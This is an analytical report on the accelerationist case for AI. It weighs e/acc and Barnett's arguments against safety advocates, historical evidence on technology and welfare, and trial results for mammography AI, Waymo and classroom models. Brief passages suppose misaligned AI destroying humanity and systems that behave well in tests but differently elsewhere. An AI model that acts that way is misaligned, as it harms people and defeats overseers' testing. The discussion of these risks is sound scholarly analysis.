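# The Accelerationist Case for AI: Progress as a Humanitarian Force, the Costs of Regulation, and Learning by Building

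## What accelerationists argue

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that technological progress, especially in AI, should go faster, or at least that governments should not slow it. Supporters argue on humanitarian grounds that new technology has done more for human welfare than almost anything else, so people die when it is held back. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land developed a different accelerationism, in which capitalism drives itself toward machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. Far-right extremists who want racial violence to hasten the collapse of society also use the term, but they have nothing else in common with accelerationists in the AI debate.

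Accelerationists' opponents are safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to slow its development, attach conditions to it or regulate it. They most fear existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both camps expect AI to determine the fate of civilization, as Axios observed in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). A third group of critics, many of them academics, dismisses both as "AI hype".

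### Who makes the case

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known statement of the view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Most of it is short declarations beginning "We believe", but Andreessen also argues that only technology can sustain growth forever. He says economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology, but rich societies are losing population and resources have limits. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, while insisting that the machine serves people. He also has money at stake, since his firm invests in technology companies. The firm still promotes the essay, and on January 1, 2026 it reissued a 2023 conversation about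 it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement that turned the view into a slogan. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and several of the first replies asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists worry about AI. Verdon recalled in a recorded conversation from March 2023, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, that the founders met in live audio chats and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

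The founders also set out a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It draws on the physicist Jeremy England's account, in which matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. The founders treat life as one product of this tendency, intelligence as a faster one, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that moves resources to wherever they are most useful. They add Fisher's theorem from population genetics, by which average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, and conclude that regulation slows a civilization's adaptation by suppressing variety. In their view, to accelerate is to follow the "will of the universe". They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future of machine minds would suit them. One reader commented on the post that the same reasoning would let a doctor leave a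 cancer patient untreated, since a decaying body also feeds a natural cycle. That objection seems right, because the existence of a natural tendency is not a reason to help it along, and nothing in the theory makes human welfare the measure of success.

Many e/acc supporters are not interested in thermodynamics. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant described most of them as apolitical people who like new technology, think a rogue AI is very unlikely, and see a ban on AI as similar to a ban on penicillin. Another participant doubted this and thought many were more interested in AI as humanity's successor.

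Progress studies is a related but more academic movement. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed the name in 2019 for research into why living standards rose and how to make them rise faster. AI is only one of its many subjects. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, Noah Smith, an economics blogger with a similarly measured outlook, distinguishes the belief that a lot of useful technology is left to discover from the belief that it will make the world better. The manifesto treats them as one. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones, for example, but thinks people will use them mostly for war.

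Matthew Barnett makes the most careful case, weighing tradeoffs as an economist would. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he counts the gains to people now alive from faster medical progress and higher incomes. He gives little weight to effects over billions of years because nobody can forecast them. Even housing policy experts, who have abundant data, disagree about what will happen over the next twenty or thirty years. Barnett does not belong to the e/acc camp and, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, still calls himself an effective altruist.

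The AI researcher Nora Belrose starts instead from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) opposes a pause (a deliberate halt to developing or releasing AI above some level of capability), partly because researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models. Unlike Andreessen, Belrose takes the danger seriously, and thinks almost all of it comes from scenarios where capabilities jump suddenly.

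AI companies make part of this case without calling themselves accelerationists. OpenAI practices iterative deployment, which means it releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people use the benefits. Companies also earn revenue from releases, so their claim that releasing systems improves safety needs independent support.

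### The argument in six premises

Put together at their strongest, these writers' arguments come to this:

1. Technological progress has been the main source of gains in human welfare.
2. AI will continue that progress.
3. Delaying AI therefore costs lives.
4. Regulators see the harms they allow and overlook the benefits they block.
5. People find and fix a technology's risks mainly by building and using it.
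6. So the burden of proof lies on those who would slow AI.

The accelerationists' opening claim, that technology has done the most to improve human life, depends on historical evidence. Andreessen cites the Green Revolution, which raised crop yields, as the answer to starvation, and vaccines as the answer to pandemics. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. Examples of inventions show that technology helped, but showing that it helped most requires long-run data on income and mortality, and a way to separate technology's contribution from that of schooling, public works and decent government.

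Extending the argument to AI requires a forecast, which Barnett bases on more than technology's general record. Barnett expects the big gains to come from general-purpose digital agents that can do people's jobs, and much less from specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that research alone would not have built. Barnett accepts that the generality that makes these agents useful also makes them risky. Trials and field studies can measure what present AI does for patients, students and workers, but they provide less evidence about systems nobody has built. The inference from technology in general to AI is also open to question. A commenter on *The technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective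 Altruism Forum, agreed that "tech=good" cannot serve as a premise for predicting what AI will do, but added that most people probably lean too far toward pessimism about anything new.

If AI would save lives, delaying it loses some of them, provided that the delay postpones the cures and that nothing else would have supplied them. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. That figure is high, since about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade. But 600 million is still far more than the 80 million expected deaths from a one-point risk of extinction in a population of eight billion. Even if AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would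 save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI prevented fewer deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough. Formal models of timing, including one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, refine this kind of calculation.

This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives, far more than 10²³ in Barnett's summary. The few billion lives saved by moving faster would be negligible by comparison. Barnett replies that an asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build their own civilization. On this view, the disaster would kill the eight billion people alive, but the long future would still be populated. The reply works only if one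 values that machine civilization roughly as much as a human one. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett grants that someone who expects AIs to lack morally relevant consciousness, or expects misaligned ones to cause immense suffering, can consistently favor delay on utilitarian grounds.

Accelerationists argue that regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. An official who approves a harmful product will face identifiable victims and their lawyers. If the official instead blocks a drug that would have worked, the people who die never learn that it could have saved them, and nobody calls a hearing. Conko (2011), in *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, adds that new products often protect people from the dangers of old ones, so keeping a product off the market also carries risks.

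Accelerationists who criticize regulation usually target the precautionary principle, the rule that possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. *The Proactionary Principle*, by the futurist Max More, objects that this rule biases institutions toward the status quo. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), writing that the principle "offers no guidance at all" because restrictions create risks too, so a strict reading would forbid them along with everything else. Weaker versions, which merely allow officials to act on incomplete evidence, escape that objection. Andreessen holds that people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, but Sunstein traces a precursor to German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. Studies of regulation can test whether regulators err toward caution,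 but they must count the harms that regulation prevented as well as the benefits it delayed.

To argue that people make technology safer by using it, Barnett cites planes, elevators and anesthesia, which improved because people used them at scale, recorded what went wrong and changed the next version. The experience of AI companies is also relevant. OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse of its early models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company described a model built for long-running tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and then restored limited use. The model was being used only inside the company at the time, so the episode supports learning from use but doesn't show that the public had to be the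 users.

Barnett and Belrose both put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. This conclusion rests on argument, and evidence can only make the burden heavier or lighter. Barnett starts from a "presumption of liberty", under which whoever wants a restriction must justify it because restriction requires coercion. Belrose argues from ordinary practice, since governments do not pause most new technologies. Good evidence can overcome this presumption, as Barnett concedes with his one-year example. The presumption also doesn't show that AI should be sped up. In a reply to Barnett, a forum user named titotal pointed out that the label "accelerationist" implies AI should move faster than it does now, yet people find it harder to adapt when change comes very quickly. The premise that people learn by using each version is a reason against halting AI, but because such learning takes time,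 it may also be a reason against hurrying.

### Weaker versions

Critics have often focused on a claim that is easier to attack than the six premises. Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". 404 Media ran the headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* and accused him of fighting a straw man. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who actually wanted to slow AI in medicine. These are fair criticisms of that passage. Murder requires intent, and if every delay that led to deaths counted as murder, so would the clinical trials that hold back drugs which turn out to work. The six premises don't require delay to be murder, and Barnett, who would accept some delays, clearly does not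 believe that it is.

The other weak version treats growth as good in itself. Andreessen comes close to this view when he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and the e/acc founders fully adopt it by making a civilization's increasing energy use the goal. In the humanitarian argument, growth matters because of what it does for people. If some kind of growth left people worse off or killed them, the argument would give no reason to want it.

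### What safety advocates answer

Safety advocates disagree about remedies. Some want a pause of a generation or longer, while others work inside AI companies and favor continuing to build, but more carefully. Some accept parts of the accelerationist case. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, includes in its list of objections to slowing down the idea that fast progress may be smoother and therefore safer.

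Few AI pessimists are hostile to technology in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic, answer the charge in *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They champion nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They even applaud some progress that hurt bystanders, such as the industrialization that raised living standards while its coal smoke gave Londoners lung cancer.

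Their exception is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky argues, in a line Belrose quotes, that "we have to get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". People who hold this view can accept most of what accelerationists say about vaccines, nuclear power and overcautious regulators. But they deny that the history of elevators and anesthesia applies to superintelligence, because its first serious failure might leave nobody alive to try again.

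## The historical record of technology and human welfare

People live much longer than they did two centuries ago, and a far smaller share of them are destitute. Participants in the AI debate generally accept this, but it is less clear how much of the improvement is due to technology.

### Two centuries of improvement

Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five. By 1990 the worldwide figure was about 93 in 1,000, and it is now about 37. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the rate has fallen by 60 percent since 1990, though 4.9 million children still died before their fifth birthday in 2024. The decline has also slowed, from 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5 percent a year since then.

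The historian James Riley estimated that average life expectancy worldwide was about 29 years in 1800 and 32 in 1900. United Nations demographers put it at about 46 in 1950 and 73 in 2024. Much of this increase reflects the fall in child deaths rather than a separate improvement, but adults also live longer.

The economic historian Michail Moatsos measured poverty by pricing a minimal basket of food, fuel and housing in each country. He found that about three-quarters of humanity could not afford it in 1820, compared with about a tenth in 2018. The World Bank now defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. By that measure, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and roughly 800 million in 2025.

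Famine has declined even more steeply. Alex de Waal, who studies its history, calculated that great famines killed close to a million people a year on average between the 1870s and the 1970s, and less than a tenth of that in the decades after 1980, even though the world had many more people. The decline was uneven. China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions, and famine returned to Sudan in 2024.

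The oldest of these numbers are reconstructed from patchy records, but the changes are so large that the errors hardly matter. The data can't identify what caused the changes, though. Much of the fall in poverty since 1990, for example, happened in China after reforms that let farming families sell their surplus and let private firms operate. De Waal blames most modern famines on war and government policy, so political changes, as well as higher crop yields, contributed a good deal to their decline.

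### How much of it technology caused

To isolate the effect of an invention, economists look for one that reached some places before others, for reasons unrelated to how healthy or rich those places were becoming. American waterworks seemed to fit, because big cities began to filter and chlorinate their drinking water in the early twentieth century, each on its own schedule. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller followed 13 of these cities from 1900 to 1936 and checked whether deaths fell faster once clean water arrived. They controlled for each city's own trend, changes that affected all cities in the same year, and the makeup of the population. They concluded that clean water explained 43 percent of the fall in total mortality and 74 percent of the fall in infant mortality.

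The second figure, clean water's share of the fall in infant mortality, was too high. Cutler and Miller had measured the effect of clean water in logarithms and then divided it by a total decline measured in ordinary percentages. The two scales nearly agree for small changes but diverge for large ones. The economist Claudia Goldin noticed the mistake, and Cutler and Miller corrected it in *Erratum*. Their coefficient for infants, −0.46, means a fall of 37 percent. The total fall was 62 percent, so clean water's share was 59 percent instead of 74. The share for total mortality barely changed, to 41 percent.

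Cutler and Miller's data had worse problems. Anderson, Charles and Rees reported in a Cato Institute research brief that 79 of the 410 infant death counts contained transcription errors, and that correcting them cut the estimated effect on infants by two-thirds. They added in a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, that using consistent population figures halved the effect on total mortality. Their own larger study, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), covered 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. It found that filtration lowered infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent, and that chlorination, sewage treatment and milk standards had no detectable effect. A reduction of that size from filtration would account for a little under a fifth of the 62 percent fall in Cutler and Miller's cities.

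In a comment published alongside, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted the data errors and a smaller effect on infants, but still credited filtration with 38 percent of the fall in total mortality. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to code years in which a city had only partly introduced a measure, and about each city's population. If such choices can halve the estimated effect of one technology in a few well-documented cities, a precise figure for technology as a whole deserves little trust.

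Anderson and his co-authors suspect that better nutrition and living conditions did more than waterworks to reduce deaths, though they call this an educated guess. The decline in tuberculosis is consistent with it. Deaths from the disease fell from 194 per 100,000 Americans in 1900 to 71 in 1930, before any drug could cure it, and according to the NBER summary, the public campaign against it contributed very little to the decline. Technology's overall role need not be smaller because filtration's was, since people ate better partly because of railways, farm machinery and refrigeration. Refrigeration is also one possible reason, according to the summary, that American infants stopped dying of diarrhea every summer, since filtration had little effect in those months.

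The Green Revolution comes closer to the evidence accelerationists need, because economists have estimated the cost of delaying it. Plant breeders released high-yielding wheat and rice in the 1960s but took much longer to produce improved cassava or sorghum. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) used this difference in timing to compare yields of crops that had a new variety with yields of crops that did not yet have one, across 90 developing countries. It then weighted the results by what each country grew before the Green Revolution began. Rice-growing countries therefore received a larger and earlier boost than cassava-growing countries, regardless of what their governments were doing.

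Gollin and colleagues estimate that the Green Revolution's new crop varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. By their estimates, if the varieties had arrived ten years later, GDP per person in the developing countries studied would have been 17 percent lower in 2010, and the world would have lost $83 trillion, about one year of global output. Population would have been 223 million larger, because families had fewer children as yields rose. Without the Green Revolution, incomes might be half their current level, but Gollin and colleagues warn that this estimate is very uncertain.

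In *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020) matched about 600,000 births in 37 countries to the crops that farmers grew nearby, and compared areas within the same country. They found that new crop varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points over a period in which it fell from 18 to 8 percent, or about a quarter to half of the decline. By 2000, this amounted to 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted each year, according to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*. A separate study of Indian districts found an effect of similar size, which makes the result more believable.

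The effect on income is less settled. Von der Goltz and colleagues cite another study, also based on the timing of new crop varieties, that found no gain in national income and a smaller manufacturing sector. They also cite a study from India that found the extra calories and fat harmed adults' health.

Both Green Revolution studies support the claim that a useful technology saves lives and that delaying it would have done great harm. They give less support to Andreessen's view that markets drive progress. The breeders worked at public institutes. Aid agencies and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations paid for the work, partly because Western governments feared revolution in the Asian and Latin American countryside. Nobody owned the seeds, so farmers could pass them to their neighbors.

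The roles of invention and organization are hardest to separate in the case of smallpox. The disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and Crawford (2019), a progress-studies writer, calls its eradication humanity's greatest triumph over disease. The vaccine dates from 1796. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the history of the eradication campaign, explains why eradication took so long. Vaccinations often failed in warm climates, and many governments could not sustain a program. A heat-stable vaccine existed by the 1920s, but it was difficult to make and few countries used it. In 1966, when 10 to 15 million people still caught smallpox every year, the World Health Assembly voted $2.4 million a year for an intensified campaign. Health workers received plentiful freeze-dried vaccine and a simple two-pronged needle. They also learned that smallpox spread more slowly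 than most people had believed, so they could stop it by finding and containing outbreaks early. The last endemic case came less than eleven years after the campaign began. According to the Center for Global Development (CGD), the effort cost $23 million a year.

Ending smallpox took both a vaccine and a campaign to deliver it, since the disease had continued to circulate for more than 170 years with the vaccine but without the campaign. Because both were necessary, one could give either all the credit, and the same difficulty affects every estimate of technology's "share". In *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024) modeled a world without vaccination and concluded that vaccines had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974 and produced 40 percent of the global fall in infant mortality. Von der Goltz and colleagues credit between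 a quarter and a half to crops, so together the two technologies would account for most of the improvement. That leaves little room for sanitation and hygiene, which even Gavi, which exists to fund vaccines, mentions in *New data shows vaccines have saved 154 million lives* (2024). The two studies cover different places and years, but the main problem with adding their estimates is that the causes overlap. A well-fed child with clean water is more likely to survive measles, whether or not she was vaccinated.

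The accelerationists' first premise, that technology is the main source of gains in human welfare, holds in a modified form. Most of these gains could not have happened without new technology, but most of the best-documented ones also needed someone, usually a government, to deliver it to people who could not have paid for it. The evidence can't show whether the technology or its delivery contributed more.

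Delivery also matters to the argument about speed. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen told Pethokoukis that productivity growth roughly halved after the late 1960s because a hostile culture and its regulators held innovators back. Yet child mortality fell quickly between 2000 and 2015, during that slump, as poor countries adopted tools that rich ones already had. Andreessen himself cites the millions who die each year from breathing indoor wood smoke, but these people lack energy technology that already exists. UNICEF projects that 27.3 million more children under five will die before 2030 on current trends, compared with 9.9 million if every country had the death rates of rich countries. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) likewise attributes most of today's child deaths to causes that proven, low-cost measures could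 prevent. AI might help with delivery, but faster invention would not by itself remove the main obstacle here, which is getting existing tools to the people who need them.

### Who received the gains

Andreessen's claim that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create comes from William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep part of the saving as extra profit until rivals copy the method and competition drives the price down. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that firms kept about 7 percent of the savings at first and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year, which left them with 2.2 percent of the savings over the life of an innovation.

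A rough calculation shows how such a small figure arises. Suppose an invention saves society $1 a year forever, and future money is worth 10 percent less for each year of waiting. The savings are then worth $10 today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20 percent a year, so it is worth 0.07 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) today, or about 23 cents, which is 2.3 percent of the total.

Accelerationists like this result because it makes the innovator's fortune look small next to the public benefit. Cafe Hayek's *That's One Heckuva Rate of Return for 'the People'!* (2018), a letter on a free-market blog, puts the general public's share at 98 percent. If innovators receive so little of the value they create, they probably innovate too little already, and the public would lose far more than they would if they were discouraged further.

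However, Nordhaus measured output and profit, which leave out harms without a market price. Leaded petrol, for example, counted as a useful product while it poisoned people. Innovators who collect 2 percent of the benefits of their work may also pay for only a small part of its damage, which is a standard argument for regulating them. The 2 percent figure is also an average over half a century of competitive American business, so it doesn't predict what share of the benefits a few AI companies would keep if rivals couldn't catch up with them.

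New technology can harm some members of the public while benefiting others. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. Their leading example is early industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Families moved into filthy, crowded cities, factory owners imposed longer hours, and handloom weavers lost a good living to machines. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, ordinary workers began to gain substantially only around the middle of the nineteenth century. By then, railways and new industries had created jobs that needed people, and workers were beginning to win unions, factory laws and eventually the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite the cotton gin, which made planters in the American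 South rich and spread slavery across the region.

Historians disagree about how long British wages lagged, and Gregory Clark's figures show workers doing better than Allen's do. But the general point holds despite this dispute. An accelerationist can fairly reply that the weavers' great-grandchildren were much richer, and that slowing the machines would have postponed their gains. The delay is a particular problem for Barnett, though, because his case rests on benefits to people now alive, and many of them would be dead if AI's benefits took fifty years to reach most workers.

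Other technologies help the poor most. Another study summarized by NBER found that chlorinating city water cut deaths among Black infants by 9 percent but had no visible effect on white infants. Chlorine was cheap, and Black and white residents lived so close together that cities could not easily supply one group without the other. Black families may also have been less able to boil their water. Filtration reduced the death rates of both groups equally.

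### What a good average can hide

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. They would look like one of the safer technologies of the twentieth century if judged by average deaths per year since then, but that record could also be the result of luck. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

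Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people is 1 percent a year. The expected toll is then 10 million deaths a year, twice the number of children under five who now die from all causes. Even at that level of risk, the chance of getting through 80 years without such a war is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent, so having avoided one for that long is weak evidence that the risk is low.

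The risk of extinction is even harder to judge from history, because only survivors can look back. They will always find that no past technology wiped out humanity, however high the risk was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow". The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks it is illusory. A safe world is more likely than a dangerous one to contain survivors, so on his view survival is evidence of safety. Even then, it is weak evidence when a technology is young. Someone who began with even odds between an annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent and one of 1 percent should, after 80 years of survival, favor the lower figure by only about two to one.

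The past still offers some evidence despite this problem. Disasters that stop short of extinction leave survivors, so if new technologies regularly killed a tenth of humanity, people would know. The deadliest event of the industrial age, the Second World War, killed about 3 percent. Accelerationists can reasonably find this somewhat reassuring, at least about technologies whose failures vary in scale.

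### Whether AI is one more technology

All of this evidence concerns technologies other than advanced AI. Whether it applies to advanced AI depends on what one compares AI with, which statisticians call the reference class.

Barnett thinks the exception that many safety advocates make for advanced AI will end up covering nearly all new technology. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would make the economy grow about ten times faster, and AI would then produce most new inventions. Barnett compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because most later technologies needed electricity.

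Like the estimates for the Green Revolution, the comparison with electricity in 1880 shows how much a pause can take away when other progress builds on the delayed technology. It is much less informative about danger. Electricity killed people and burned down buildings, but engineers could study each accident and switch off the current, and nobody had reason to fear that one failure would kill everyone.

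The losses from a pause also depend on what it stops. One reply to Barnett is that if AI were frozen at its 2027 level of intelligence, the economy would still grow by more than 5 percent a year as businesses put existing systems into robots and other uses. On that view, a pause is more like a ban on larger generators than a ban on electricity. Barnett answers that most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, and that training robots also requires those chips.

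Barnett also denies that the danger is new in kind. Farming peoples destroyed entire hunter-gatherer cultures. For the members of those cultures it was the end of the world, and they could not have cared much that humanity as a whole survived. Barnett is still glad that agriculture came and would accept a similar tradeoff now, with digital minds among the beneficiaries, while hoping for peaceful coexistence and calling a violent outcome a tragedy. This is a major concession in a defense of technology's record, because Barnett accepts that a great advance can be a catastrophe for the people living through it and elsewhere puts those people's interests first.

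Critics object that "technology" is so broad a category, including ploughs, insulin pumps, computer viruses and nerve gas, that a good opinion of the whole is almost no guide to an unusual member. Governments have restricted chemical and nuclear weapons without any obvious loss to human progress. One could as easily classify a very capable AI as a weapon or an alien mind, and reach a gloomier forecast.

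Some accelerationists respond that nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so the only honest choice is to judge AI by the record of technology as a whole, which offers the most examples. But more examples help only if they resemble the case at hand. Nobody can learn from successful vaccines and kitchen appliances how a machine behaves when it can outthink the people supervising it. Barnett more modestly treats "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb, like "lying is bad", that strong evidence can override. This position is sensible and easier to defend, but the rule concerns what usually happens. A person can believe that AI has a 90 percent chance of being the best invention in history and still refuse a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, especially an irreversible one.

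Evidence about AI itself would do more to settle this than further argument over categories. Barnett's case would be stronger if AI's failures grew gradually with its abilities, if small accidents gave warning of larger ones, and if fixes that worked on weak systems kept working on strong ones. Most technologies in the historical record behaved this way. The critics' case would be stronger if serious faults appeared only above some level of ability, or if systems behaved well in tests but differently elsewhere, because a long run of good results would then be as weak a sign of safety as 80 years without a nuclear war. The electricity comparison can also be tested. If economies kept growing quickly on AI models that had stopped improving, a pause would do much less harm than Barnett expects.

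## Trials and field studies of AI's benefits so far

The best evidence on whether AI is improving human welfare, as earlier technologies did, comes from studies that counted cancers, crashes or test marks. Some examined narrow systems, which do one job, such as reading mammograms or driving a car. Others examined general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Safety advocates mainly want to slow the development of the most capable general-purpose models, and a government could do that without delaying AI that reads mammograms.

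### Narrow systems

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the work. According to Lund University, AI marked suspicious spots and gave each scan a risk score, which was used to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ordinary double reading. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

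HealthDay (2026) reported on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI or to standard double reading by radiologists. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With nearly 53,000 women in each group, that is about 11 fewer such cancers in the AI group, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught a significantly larger share of cancers than the 73.8 percent caught by double reading, with no more false alarms, according to epocrates. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarizes earlier results from the trial, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. This labor saving is the most secure benefit, because nobody yet knows whether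 the extra detections save lives. Some of those cancers might never have harmed anyone.

Driverless cars have produced a much larger effect. Waymo publishes the crash record of its robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas, where they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whoever was at fault, was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. In total, Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

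Waymo's comparison with human drivers was not a randomized trial, and the company analyzed its own data, although it publishes the data and its methods have passed peer review. The comparison leaves out freeways and snowy cities, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to show a fall in deaths specifically. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with recent car models and still found 90 percent fewer injury claims. Better data would probably shrink Waymo's advantage, but these flaws are unlikely to account for all of it.

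There is much less evidence for rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could exhale an average of 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could exhale 20.3 mL less, according to BiopharmaTrend (2025). The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest change patients would notice at about 80 mL. The result is promising, but each of the trial's four groups had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the drug helps patients live longer.

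### General-purpose models

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi and neighboring Kiambu, built GPT-4o into its electronic medical records. The model read what clinicians typed and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

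Expert reviewers found that the officers with AI wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but their patients did not clearly fare better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as deaths. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because the model cost four cents per patient and the AI group spent 15 cents less on antibiotics.

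An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), examined an almost identical tool at Penda and estimated that it would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Fewer errors need not produce a measurable improvement in health, because most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, and the rest may not take their medicine or may have an illness that the clinic cannot treat.

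Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 math classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The students worked in pairs on a lesson their teacher had prepared, and Gemini mostly asked them questions. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

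Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate, and the novelty of the devices may explain some of the gain. Students who were already good at math gained the most. *One Click Away*, a longer trial, found a smaller effect. It followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years and found that practice on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

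These studies give some support to the premise that AI will improve people's lives as earlier technologies have. The largest measured benefit comes from a system built only to drive. General-purpose models have helped some students, but the studies have not yet shown that they make patients healthier. Barnett can reply that these are early models, far less capable than the agents he is counting on. Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer versions to do better.

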